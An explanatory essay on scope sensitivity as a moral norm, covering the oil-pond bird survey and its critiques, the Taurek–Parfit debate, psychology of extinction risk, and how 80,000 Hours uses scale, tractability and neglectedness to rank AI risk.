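# Scope sensitivity: weighting problems by their size when choosing what to work on, and the case of AI risk

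## What is scope sensitivity, and how did it become a norm?

Scope sensitivity is the norm that, other things equal, concern and effort should increase with the size of a problem. Someone who follows it will put more work into a disease that kills a million people a year than into one that kills a thousand, if the same work would prevent the same share of deaths from each. The norm is most common in two overlapping communities, the rationalists, who gather around the website LessWrong and try to reason better, and the effective altruists, who use evidence and argument to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Members of both have used it to argue that more people should work on the dangers of advanced AI. Psychologists and economists study a related tendency, called scope insensitivity or scope neglect, in which people's valuations seem to rise little or not at all with the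 size of the problem.

Scope is the size of a problem or benefit, such as the number of lives or animals affected. An oil spill that threatens 20,000 birds has ten times the scope of one that threatens 2,000.

Expected value extends the comparison to uncertain outcomes. It is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford organisation that supports the movement, gives an example on its web page *Core EA principles*. A 10% chance of saving 100 lives is worth 10 lives in expectation, which is better than saving 5 for certain.

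Marginal impact is the difference that one more person or dollar makes, and it can be greater for a smaller problem. Suppose one disease kills a million people a year and another kills 10,000, but donors have already paid for the cheap treatments for the first. If another $100,000 would prevent either 5 deaths from the first disease or 50 from the second, the money does more good against the second, even though the second is a hundredth the size in scope.

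An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. If we count only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, lowering the chance of imminent extinction by a tenth of a percentage point saves 8 million lives in expectation. In *Debating myself on whether "extra lives lived" are as good as "deaths prevented"*, Karnofsky asks whether preventing extinction is more like saving 8 billion lives, the 80 billion of the next ten generations, or 625 quadrillion, an estimate of how many people could ever be born. Under these counts, the same reduction in risk saves 8 million, 80 million or 625 trillion lives in expectation, so the scope of an existential risk depends heavily on a prior view about whose lives count.

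### From a bias to a norm

Much of the norm's later influence goes back to *Scope Insensitivity*, a short blog post that Eliezer Yudkowsky published on 14 May 2007. Yudkowsky is an AI researcher whose essays became the founding texts of LessWrong. The post opens with a survey in which three groups offered $80, $78 and $88 to save 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. Drawing on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, Yudkowsky explained that people picture a single exhausted bird, and their feeling about it largely determines how much they offer. The picture is the same for any of these numbers, since nobody can visualise 2,000 birds at once. He also allowed that people might be paying for a sense of having done their duty, and the price of that feeling doesn't depend on the number of birds either. Since both explanations imply that the feeling carries almost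 no information about scope, he concluded that a person who wants to help effectively has to reason from the numbers.

This argument joins a descriptive claim, that valuations barely change with scope, to a normative one, that they should. The descriptive claim could be true even if the normative one is false. Perhaps the respondents made no mistake, because they cared that somebody dealt with the oil rather than how many birds were saved. A commenter under the post offered a milder defence. Someone who would pay $100 to save 10 swans cannot pay $1 million to save 100,000, and might sensibly offer a fair share of what the whole rescue would cost. That offer would depend on their budget and their view of other people's contributions, as well as on how much they value swans. Deriving the norm from the survey requires a premise about value, for example that each further life saved matters as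 much as the first.

Yudkowsky supplied that premise in January 2008, in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*. Three lives, he wrote, "are one and one and one", no matter how many other people are doing better or worse elsewhere. Let V(n) be the value of saving n lives. If saving one more life always adds V(1), however many others are already safe, then V(n) = n × V(1), and saving ten times as many lives has ten times the value. Yudkowsky separated the claim that two harms are worse than one from the claim that they are exactly twice as bad, and accepted both.

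One of Yudkowsky's arguments starts from an experiment in which two Israeli psychologists asked people to contribute to a costly treatment, either for a group of eight sick children or for one child from the group. The target sum was the same in both cases, but people gave far more for the single child. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that the brain fails to multiply by eight than that the result reflects a moral truth. If it did reflect one, he argued, one child's good fortune would lower the value of another's, and the billions of other children in the world would already have made it pointless to help this one.

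Yudkowsky also argued from repeated choices. Suppose a donor with $100 can either put $20 into each of five efforts that save 5,000 lives apiece or put everything into one effort that saves 50,000. If the donor scores each effort by the square root of the number of lives it saves, each small effort gets about 71 points. The five together get about 354, more than the large effort's 224, so the donor chooses them and saves 25,000 people instead of 50,000. The donor can avoid this by taking the square root of the total number saved, which gives the five small efforts 158 points and the large one 224. But then the value of rescuing a village depends on how many strangers someone has rescued elsewhere, which Yudkowsky rejects. The argument is a good reason to count lives across all of one's decisions and to prefer saving more of them. It does not by itself establish that value is exactly proportional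 to the number of lives saved, which still depends on the claim that each life's value is independent of the rest.

### Should the numbers count?

The philosopher John Taurek had rejected the premise three decades earlier. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagined owning a supply of a drug that six strangers will die without. One of them needs the whole supply, and each of the other five needs only a fifth. Taurek would flip a coin to give all six an even chance, although many people find it obvious that the owner should save the five. He would also flip a coin with fifty people on one side and one on the other.

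Taurek first argued that if the drug belonged to the one man, whom he calls David, then David would wrong nobody by taking it. He saw no reason why a third party could not take David's side as David himself may. He then attacked the idea that five deaths are worse than one. David's death is worse for David, and the deaths of the five are worse for each of them, but nobody suffers the total, just as many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone's migraine. Taurek was happy to add up the value of objects, and would rescue five from a fire before one if all six were equally valuable. But he thought people's losses matter because of what each loss means to the person who suffers it, and dying is no greater a loss to someone because four others die as well.

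Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that David's permission to save himself does not pass to a bystander who loses nothing either way. If it did, the bystander could also let one stranger die to save another stranger's arm, a consequence that Taurek accepted and few others would. Parfit also argued that suffering can be summed across people. One person suffers more from fifty headaches than from one, even if they never feel all fifty at once. In the same sense, he argued, there is more suffering when fifty people have a headache each, even though nobody feels the total. To the claim that saving the larger group fails to show equal concern, Parfit answered, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

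Most moral philosophers have sided with Parfit, and his reply is hard to resist when the choice is between saving some lives and saving others. But Taurek also gave numbers a role, which is less often noticed. He considered a coastguard captain whose ship lies between a crowded north shore and a nearly empty south shore as a volcano erupts. The captain may well have a duty to sail north, he wrote, because people who share a ship, and do not know where on the island an eruption will catch them, could all agree in advance to a rule that gives each of them the best chance of rescue. So even someone who rejects adding up value across people can want governments to spend shared money according to how many people it helps. The agreement breaks down when people know beforehand that they belong to the minority, because southerners who will always be few would be paying for a ship that goes north.

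### Torture and dust specks

Adding up harms across people seems far less acceptable when the harms differ in size. Yudkowsky posed an extreme case in *Torture vs. Dust Specks*, published on 30 October 2007. He asked readers to choose between fifty years of torture for one person and a momentary, barely noticeable dust speck in the eye for each of 3^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many 3s. In the scenario, the specks cause no later harm, such as car crashes. Yudkowsky chose the torture.

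The reasoning again relies on the premise about value. If each speck is bad by some fixed amount d, and the torture is bad by a finite amount T, then more than T/d specks are worse than the torture. Anyone who wants to spare the one victim must reject some part of this argument.

One could hold that a speck is too slight to have any moral weight, so that d is zero. Parfit described this kind of response for minor pains, and showed how to block it by supposing that each small harm is bad enough to count. One could instead hold that small harms count but that no number of them equals a great one. Parfit replied that a single person might well prefer one day of agony to a thousand days of lesser pain, and that it would be odd if the thousand days became less bad by falling on a thousand people. Yudkowsky objected that if great harms had absolute priority, small ones would never affect a decision,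 because some minute effect on the great ones would always settle it first.

Parfit suggested accepting that the many small harms may be the worse outcome, but denying that this decides what to do. The claims of the person who faces the great harm could be more urgent. This position gives up consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its outcomes, but keeps the rule that numbers count between equal harms. It is probably the easiest position to hold for someone who wants to save five lives over one and cannot accept the torture. The critic Émile Torres wrote that most philosophers would vehemently object to Yudkowsky's conclusion. In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog called Torres's account extremely misleading and defended the conclusion. A donor comparing two ways of preventing deaths doesn't need to settle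 this dispute.

### Three strengths of the norm

People use "scope sensitivity" for claims of different strength. The weakest is that helping more people is better than helping fewer at equal cost, so saving 1,000 lives is better than saving 10. Parfit's reply to Taurek is enough to support this claim.

A stronger claim is that value is proportional to number, so that saving 1,000 lives is 100 times as good as saving 10. The usual expected-value calculations depend on this claim. Someone who believes only that saving more lives is better cannot say whether a 10% chance of saving 100 lives is better than saving 5 for certain, because that depends on how much better it is to save 100 than 5. Proportionality without an upper limit also leads towards fanaticism, the view that even a tiny chance of a large enough gain is better than a certain, moderate gain.

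The strongest claim is that size overrides other considerations, including promises, rights, ties to friends and the difference between a grave harm and a trivial one. Proportionality does not imply this, since someone can believe that a thousand lives are worth a hundred times as much as ten and still refuse to kill an innocent person to save the thousand. Yudkowsky comes close to the strongest claim when he writes that with lives at stake he will "shut up and multiply".

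### How effective altruists adopted it

The norm is hard to follow in practice because it requires people to distrust their feelings, which are much of what moves them to give. Yudkowsky addressed this problem in "Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately" (April 2009). He advised people to stop looking for one act that provides both "fuzzies", the warm feelings that come from helping, and "utilons", units of good actually done. A person can get the warm feelings from a small kindness to somebody nearby, then choose a charity by expected good per dollar rather than by feeling.

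Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, gave the norm a more personal form in "On Caring" (October 2014). Soares admitted to being unable to feel the size of large numbers and proposed estimating what it would be worth to help one oiled bird, then multiplying by the number of birds. The result soon exceeds anyone's time and money, and there are many problems besides oil spills. Soares treated it as a measure of how much the problem matters, not of how much one person could be expected to give, which partly answers the commenter with the swans. On this view, a person can care about a problem without feeling an emotion that matches its size.

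Both writers were comfortable with utilitarian arithmetic. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, tried to separate the norm from it in "Scope-sensitive ethics" (2021). He saw utilitarianism's core intuition as the idea that it is good to bring about more of what is valuable in individual lives and less of what is bad in them. People can endorse that without agreeing on a single measure of welfare or believing that everyone is obliged to maximise it. Ngo's version is close to the weakest version above, but adds expected outcomes, and people with quite different moral theories can share it.

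The Centre for Effective Altruism has made a similar choice. Its chief executive, Zach Robinson, wrote in 2024 that it would stay "principles-first", promoting four core principles rather than a fixed answer about which cause matters most. Scope sensitivity comes first, followed by impartiality, a truth-seeking "scout mindset" and the recognition of tradeoffs. An earlier version of the principle, on the Centre's undated principles page, is a commitment to put actions that benefit more lives ahead of actions that benefit a few, because "saving a billion lives is more important than saving ten". This commits the Centre only to the claim that more is better. Expected value, thinking on the margin and consequentialism appear further down the page, among ideas the Centre is somewhat less confident in.

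The version of the principle in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA press kit*, last updated in November 2026, still compares a billion with ten, but adds that the difference "isn't just a matter of degree" but "a fundamental difference in scale" that should guide where people focus their efforts. This is hard to square with proportionality, on which saving a billion lives differs from saving ten only in degree, being a hundred million times as good. In practice, the addition shifts the principle from comparing actions to choosing problems. It doesn't let size override everything else, and the Centre notes elsewhere in the press kit that many effective altruists also care about rights, freedom and inequality for their own sake. But the new wording doesn't mention marginal impact, which can favour working on the smaller problem.

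## Does the bird study show that people ignore scale?

The survey about drowning birds began as research for Exxon, which expected a large damages claim. In March 1989 its tanker Exxon Valdez had run aground in Alaska and fouled a coast that many Americans cared about but would never visit. Economists use the term nonuse value for what such a place is worth to people who don't use it. No market sets a price on this, so researchers usually estimate it by contingent valuation, which means surveying people about the most they would pay for a good. A US appeals court ruled the same year that polluters could owe damages for lost nonuse value if there was a reliable way to measure it. Exxon could therefore owe much more if such surveys worked, so it hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina to study them.

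*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) concluded that the surveys were too inaccurate for damage claims, which suited Exxon. Exxon's funding is a reason to read the study closely, but probably not to dismiss it. William Desvousges later recalled expecting the bird survey to pass its test, and his co-author Kevin Boyle wrote that Exxon did not pressure the team over what to study or how. However, Exxon had circulated the list of research ideas that the team responded to.

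### What the shoppers answered

In May and June 1991, 1,205 shoppers at two Georgia malls, one in suburban Atlanta and one in the smaller city of Gainesville, filled in the bird questionnaire. Recruiters sought adults who were not full-time students. Each shopper read that waterfowl migrating through the middle of the United States were dying in ponds of waste oil, and that a proposed federal rule would make the owners cover the ponds with wire nets. Oil companies would pass the cost on to consumers. Each questionnaire gave one of three figures, chosen at random, for the number of birds the nets would save a year: 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. The shoppers then wrote down the most their household "would agree to pay each year in higher prices" for the nets.

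The researchers excluded 350 answers, or 29%. Of these, 206 contained no usable number. Another 95 were offers of zero, which the researchers classed as protests, for example because the person thought their household should not have to pay. The other 49 were offers that were very large for the household's income or had too much influence on the statistical models. Less strict exclusion rules led to the same conclusions.

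| Birds saved per year | Usable answers | Mean offer | Standard deviation | Median offer | Mean offer per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $187 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $132 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $166 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

Taken literally, these answers imply that a household would pay 4 cents per bird for the first 2,000 birds but only $8 in total for the next 198,000, which is about 0.004 cents per bird, or a thousandth as much.

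The standard deviations are around twice the means, so the means are imprecise. A rough calculation from the table puts the true difference between the smallest and largest groups anywhere from a fall of $21 to a rise of $37. The data are therefore consistent with a true rise of almost half, but not with anything close to a hundredfold rise. One of the team's statistical models gave means of $81, $80 and $123 for the three groups, and the rise to $123 was weakly significant. The team preferred a model that fitted better and gave $59, $59 and $71. They also noted that a gap of that size would have been statistically significant if the groups had been at least twice as large. The offers barely rose, but the study was too small to show that they did not rise at all.

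A rarely cited companion experiment in the same malls gave an odder result. Some shoppers valued a programme to limit the damage from small oil spills, and others valued one that covered large spills as well. The mean offer was $144 for the small-spill programme and $95 for the broader one. Anyone who cares about oil spills should value the broader programme at least as much. When people said yes or no to a stated price, 34% agreed to pay $1,000 a year, but only 3% went that high when they had to name their own figure. Because the answers depended so much on how the question was asked, the price per bird is not a good measure of what anyone thinks a bird is worth.

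### Why the offers barely moved

Yudkowsky's explanation that people picture a single bird comes from *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999), which calls this valuation by prototype. The paper argues that people do the same in judgements that don't involve money. When they look back on a painful experience, they judge it largely by how bad a typical moment was and neglect how long the experience lasted. Adding a period of milder pain at the end can even make the whole experience seem less unpleasant.

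On this account, a dollar figure in a survey works much like a score for how strongly someone feels. Kahneman and Ritov had asked 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco museum to assess public problems, 37 in all. Some visitors said what they would pay towards a solution, while others rated the problem's importance, their political support for acting on it or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The amounts ranked the problems in much the same order as each of the ratings did, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.84. If the amounts express a feeling, there is no particular reason to expect them to grow a hundredfold when the number of birds does. Kahneman and colleagues presented the specific image of one oil-soaked bird as more of a guess.

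Yudkowsky's other explanation, the sense of having done one's duty, comes from *Valuing public goods* (Kahneman and Knetsch, 1992), which calls it the purchase of moral satisfaction. Kahneman and Knetsch asked some people what they would pay for better disaster preparedness and others what they would pay for just one part of it, better rescue equipment and personnel. The two groups offered about the same amount, perhaps because rescue equipment provides as much moral satisfaction as a whole preparedness programme. *Does Willingness to Pay Reflect the Purchase of Moral Satisfaction?* (Nickerson, 1995) re-examines this hypothesis.

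Valuation by prototype and moral satisfaction both predict that offers stay flat as the number of birds rises, so the bird study cannot decide between them. Baron and Greene ran 11 experiments on the question in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (1996). Their results generally did not fit the idea that people want a warm glow, treat the question as a request for a contribution, or have a fixed budget for certain kinds of good. They favoured an explanation based on prominence, in which people give too much weight to whatever feature of the good stands out. This explanation is closer to valuation by prototype than to moral satisfaction.

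Some of the shoppers may also have estimated what the programme would cost instead of what it was worth to them. Desvousges and colleagues found many people doing this when they tested drafts of their questionnaires. Others talked about their usual charitable gifts or their fair share of the bill. The team added a sentence in bold type to discourage this, but it may not have worked on everyone. The nets and ponds were the same in all three versions, so a person guessing at a share of the cost would have had no reason to offer more for 200,000 birds.

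### When human lives are at stake

*Scope Insensitivity* also cites studies that varied the number of human deaths. In one, which Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell described in 1995, the risk from chlorinated drinking water rose from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, a factor of about 600. The amount people would pay to reduce the risk rose only by a factor of four, from $3.78 to $15.23. Limited budgets can hardly explain this, since most households could afford $16. In one of their experiments, Baron and Greene varied the number of lives saved by a factor of ten and found no effect on what people would pay.

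In 1997, David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found that people did respond to scale, but to the share of a problem solved. People gave much more support to a health programme that would save 4,500 Rwandan refugees in a camp of 11,000 (41%) than to one that would save the same number in a camp of 250,000 (under 2%). They also wanted a cure to save far more lives before they would fund it if the disease killed 290,000 people a year than if it killed 15,000. Judging by share is harder to defend than offering about the same amount to save different numbers of birds, because a refugee's life is worth no less in a larger camp.

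The drinking-water result may reflect how people read small risks more than how they value lives. Carson, Flores and Meade (2001), in *Contingent Valuation*, accepted that surveys about small health risks have a problem with scope, and blamed poor communication. They pointed to an experiment by Phaedra Corso, James Hammitt and John Graham, who described changes in risk in several ways. People's offers hardly responded to the size of the change when it was described only in words, but rose almost in proportion to it with one of the visual displays. This is difficult to explain if people do not care how many die.

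### Did the shoppers make a mistake?

The bird questionnaire gave each number of deaths as a share of the 8.5 million waterfowl on the migration route. The 2,000 deaths were "much less than 1 percent", the 20,000 were "less than 1 percent" and the 200,000 were "about 2 percent". Carson and colleagues thought that anyone looking at these percentages would see much smaller differences between the programmes. A respondent who cared about the survival of the flock rather than each bird could reasonably have judged all three losses to be minor. The objection makes it much less clear that offers should have risen with the number of birds, though it does not show that they did. Desvousges, Gable and colleagues (1993), in *Contingent valuation*, read the result similarly, as a sign that people struggle to value such small changes in a population.

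Each shopper also saw only one of the numbers. Boyle later pointed out that this is a harder test than people face in a shop, where they can compare alternatives. Without a comparison, 20,000 and 200,000 dead birds both just seem like a lot. When researchers ask the same person to value several amounts, people almost always offer more for larger amounts, although critics reply that they may only be trying to look consistent.

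Kahneman and colleagues agreed that neglect of scope is "neither universal nor absolute", and described an unpublished experiment in which size was easier to see. Kahneman and Ritov told people that the population of some species in a nature reserve had fallen by a certain percentage, and varied both the species and the percentage. Some participants rated how important the problem was. Others said how much of a $40 contribution to a general environmental fund they would divert to that species. Larger declines raised both measures, but by about the same amount for popular and unpopular species. People seem to have treated size as one more feature of the problem and added it to how much they valued the animal. If they had multiplied the two, a larger decline would have raised the measures more for popular species.

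As the commenter with the swans argued, household budgets are another reason not to expect proportional offers. Had offers risen in proportion from $80, people would have offered $8,000 a year to save 200,000 birds, or roughly a quarter of the average respondent's income. Many such offers would have been excluded, because the researchers discarded any offer above 25% of a household's income, and nearly all the outliers they removed were offers of $1,000 or more. The missing hundredfold increase is therefore not proof of irrationality. But a limited budget cannot explain why the mean rose only to $88 and not to, say, $160, which would still have been only about half a percent of income.

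### How much should valuations respond?

The bird study had an unusually direct influence on policy. While preparing rules for oil-spill damages, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether contingent valuation was reliable enough to use. The panel's 1993 report mentioned the bird study and called for a scope test, in which researchers ask separate groups to value different amounts of a good and check whether the answers differ.

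Carson and colleagues argued that most surveys show sensitivity to scope. Of the studies since 1984 that had compared separate groups, 31 found that people offered more money for a larger benefit and four did not. Four meta-analyses, which combined results from many studies of outdoor recreation, air quality, wetlands and groundwater, also found that valuations varied in the expected direction. Carson and colleagues blamed most failures on short surveys with vague descriptions, and contrasted them with long face-to-face interviews that used maps and photographs. Some failures also came from weak statistical tests. Peter Diamond and colleagues had reported no significant difference between offers to protect wilderness areas of different sizes, but Carson and Flores ran a more sensitive test, on the number of acres, and found a clear difference. Carson's side had its own stake in the dispute,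 since Carson had run large surveys for government agencies and Meade worked at NOAA. Still, the count is strong evidence against the claim that people generally ignore scope.

However, one of the tests that Carson counted as a clear success compared restoring two obscure fish species with restoring the same fish plus the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon. Kahneman and colleagues objected that people may care more about eagles than about fish, in which case the higher offers are weak evidence of sensitivity to scope. A survey can also pass a scope test with a very small increase in offers if enough people take part, so the size of the increase matters more than whether there is one. The final column below converts several results into the percentage by which offers would rise for each tenfold increase in scope, if they rose at a steady rate. Offers proportional to scope would rise by 900%.

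| What people valued | Increase in scope | Change in offers | Rise per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving birds from oil ponds | 100 times | up 10% | 5% |
| Protecting wilderness areas | 57 times | up 28% | 15% |
| Reducing risk from drinking water | 600 times | 4 times | 65% |
| Preventing non-fatal road injuries | 3 times | up 29% | 70% |
| Saving lives (Baron and Greene) | 10 times | no effect | 0% |

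Kahneman and colleagues collected these examples to support an argument, so the examples are not a representative sample. The experiment with visual displays shows that much larger responses are possible, but even the strongest responses in the table are far less than proportional.

It is unclear how much more people should offer to save more birds, because they may have good reasons to value additional birds less. Carson and colleagues suggested that the public often wants a reasonable amount of an environmental good and not much more. Diamond proposed an "add-up" test that allows for this. What people will pay for two things together should equal what they will pay for the first, plus what they will pay for the second once they have the first, with a small adjustment for the money already spent. In the bird study, the means imply that people who have paid to save 2,000 birds should offer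 only $8 to save a further 198,000. If a separate group offered $80 for those further birds, the answers would be inconsistent, however quickly people lose interest in additional birds.

Kahneman and colleagues thought that surveys would rarely pass this test. They cited a study by Michael Kemp and Christopher Maxwell in which people said they would pay $85 for protection against oil spills off Alaska when asked about it alone. When people first said what they would pay for environmental programmes in general and then divided up that sum, Alaska got 29 cents. Carson and colleagues replied that any public good should be worth less to people once they have paid for others, because they have less money left and some of the goods are substitutes. That could account for a substantial drop, but a fall by a factor of almost 300 is a lot to explain this way. In 2010, Boyle still described detecting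 a response to scope as difficult. The most reasonable reading is that valuations usually rise with scope, but often by too little to be a good guide to how much larger one problem is than another.

### From paying to choosing

Most of these surveys ask how much a household would pay. Someone choosing a problem to work on has usually already decided how much time or money to give, and needs to know where it should go. Budgets and fair shares then matter much less, because the donor can help more people without giving more. One reader of *Scope Insensitivity* suggested testing this directly by giving people a fixed sum that must go to charity and asking how they want it spent.

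In the $40 experiment, people gave more money to species with larger declines. But they gave size too little weight for the species they cared about most, because they added the size of the decline to how much they cared instead of multiplying the two. This is a good practical reason to compare problems side by side and do the multiplication on paper, particularly when a problem is large and doesn't involve an appealing animal.

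The surveys cannot show which quantity to multiply. A person who cares about each bird and a person who cares about the survival of the flock will put different numbers into the calculation, and neither is misreading the questionnaire. The surveys also cannot show that each life adds the same value, and that premise would be no better supported if the shoppers in Georgia had offered $8,000.

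## How does weighting problems by size lead to AI risk?

If people's concern rises too slowly with scope, they should misjudge the largest problems most, and few problems are larger than human extinction. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*, applied research on scope neglect to disasters of this size. He argued that a threat of 100 million deaths does not make people ten times as determined as a threat of 10 million. He also suspected that the idea of extinction triggers "a different mode of thinking", in which people who would never hurt a child wonder aloud whether humanity deserves to survive. He suggested that the phrase "end of the world" makes them think of myths and films rather than the deaths of everyone they know.

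Yudkowsky called this an anecdotal observation and noted that nobody had yet run experiments on the psychology of existential risk. He also warned against using psychology to settle factual questions. If people neglect a possible disaster because of a bias, their neglect isn't evidence that the disaster is likely.

### Do people think extinction is uniquely bad?

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports experiments adapted from a thought experiment of Parfit's. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. Choosing the second means judging extinction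 uniquely bad, much worse even than a disaster from which humanity could recover.

Other groups saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. Participants in a third group read that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members and go on to a long future. Those in a fourth read that if humanity survived, it would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table shows the share in each group who judged extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking.

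| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long-term consequences. This is different from ignoring scope. In a world of 8 billion people, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion, so anyone who counts only the people alive today should say that the first is greater, as most participants did. The reminder roughly doubled the share who chose the second difference. This suggests that many had not thought about future people at all, although the reminder may also have hinted at the answer the researchers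 had in mind.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) later compared extinction with more ordinary problems. The median estimate of the chance of extinction within a century was 5% among American participants and 15% among Chinese participants. The median chance that would make preventing extinction society's very highest priority was higher, at 30% for Americans and 40% for Chinese participants. When asked about extinction on its own, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. But when another American group ranked eight issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

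Coleman and colleagues tried two ways of changing these priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. This lowered the median probability of extinction at which they would make preventing it the top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave preventing extinction no more weight relative to healthcare, education and other issues. In another experiment, some participants took 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value. The training did not change their priorities, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among those without it.

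A sensible ranking of problems depends on both their size and what society can do about them. A 5% chance that everyone dies means 400 million expected deaths, so ranking it below homelessness looks like severe scope neglect. But someone who thinks that even a huge effort would barely change the odds could put healthcare first without ignoring size. In one of the surveys, 92% thought humanity could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly, though the researchers did not ask by how much.

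### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists usually compare problems by their scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale is the good done by solving a given share of the problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more person or dollar increases those resources. Each can be written as a ratio:

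- scale = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra person

When we multiply the three, the middle terms cancel and leave the good done per extra person, which is the marginal impact.

Suppose problem A has 1,000,000 units of good at stake and 10,000 people working on it, and doubling the effort would solve 1% of it. Problem B has 10,000 units at stake and 10 people working on it, and doubling the effort would solve 10% of it.

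| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving 1% of the problem | 10,000 units | 100 units |
| Share solved by 1% more effort | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Increase in effort from one more person | 0.01% | 10% |
| Good done by one more person | 1 unit | 100 units |

Problem A is a hundred times larger than problem B, but one more person does a hundred times as much good on B. Doubling the effort on A would take 10,000 people and do 10,000 units of good, or one unit per person. Doubling it on B would take only ten people and do 1,000 units, or 100 per person.

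The calculation spreads the benefit of a doubling evenly over the new workers. In practice, early workers often achieve more than later ones. A common way to model this is with logarithmic returns, where every doubling of effort solves the same share of the problem. The first extra person then does about 1.4 units of good on A and 138 on B, so the comparison hardly changes. However, B's advantage shrinks as people join it. Once about 1,000 people are working on B, an extra person would do as much good on A as on B.

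### How 80,000 Hours ranks AI risk

*How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* describes how this framework led 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, to AI. The nonprofit started in 2009 with global poverty, where it thinks a person can do about 100 times as much good as on social problems in rich countries. Looking for problems that were larger and more neglected, it moved on to factory farming, which by its count kills around a trillion animals a year, and then to existential risks, because these could prevent future generations from existing. It has ranked AI first since 2016. Its current top three problems, which it considers nearly tied, are loss of control of advanced AI systems, the use of AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics. It places global health and climate change in a lower group.

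The estimates of the risk collected in 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* vary enormously. In 2021, the researcher Joe Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 5%, and later raised it to more than 10%. Reviewers of his report gave figures from 0.00002% to more than 77%. In a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% among AI experts. AI has advanced a great deal since people made these estimates, and 80,000 Hours thinks this has probably raised the risk.

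The case for working on AI risk also rests on its neglectedness. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as intended, and control, which means preventing disaster if they don't. Only tens of people work directly on AI-enabled concentration of power. 80,000 Hours also estimates that AI risk receives less than 1% as much investment as global health. If the two problems were equally large and tractable, logarithmic returns would make extra work on AI risk about 100 times as effective. 80,000 Hours thinks AI risk is less tractable but also larger, and considers 100 times a plausible overall figure.

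The guide's other calculation assumes that 10,000 people could together lower the risk by 1%, which it equates with saving 80 million lives, or 8,000 each. That is perhaps 20 times as many as one of them could save by earning money and giving to global health over a career. This is right only if the chance of everyone dying falls by a full percentage point. If the 10,000 people instead remove one hundredth of a 10% risk, the chance falls by only a tenth of a point, and each person saves 800 lives, about twice as many as by giving to global health. If the risk is 1%, removing a hundredth of it saves 80 lives per person, so giving to global health would save more.

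80,000 Hours considers its figure an underestimate because it leaves out future generations. If future generations are excluded, the case for AI over global health depends on tractability at least as much as on scale. Tractability is the hardest of the three factors to estimate, because nobody can count the catastrophes that a research project has prevented. In the 2023 survey, most AI researchers said alignment was harder than other problems in their field.

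### Has the field become too large to be neglected?

The number of people working on AI risk has grown quickly. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) raised 80,000 Hours' estimate from 300 to 400. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) also counted about 400 people in 2022, and 1,100 in 2025, including 600 in technical research. Since that count covers only organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, 80,000 Hours thinks a few thousand people now work on major AI risks. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told a reader that thousands of people, rather than tens of thousands, work on misalignment alone.

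Under logarithmic returns, an extra person's contribution is inversely proportional to the number of people already working on the problem. Growth from 400 to 1,100 people would therefore cut it to about 36% of what it was. Growth from 300 to 3,000 would cut it to a tenth, although some of that increase comes from counting more kinds of work. The argument from neglectedness is therefore clearly weaker than it was in 2022, but the overall case is weaker only if scale and tractability have not risen enough to compensate. Both may have risen, since powerful AI seems closer and there are more concrete research projects to join. A larger field can also make newcomers more productive by giving them mentors and tools, an effect the logarithmic model does not include.

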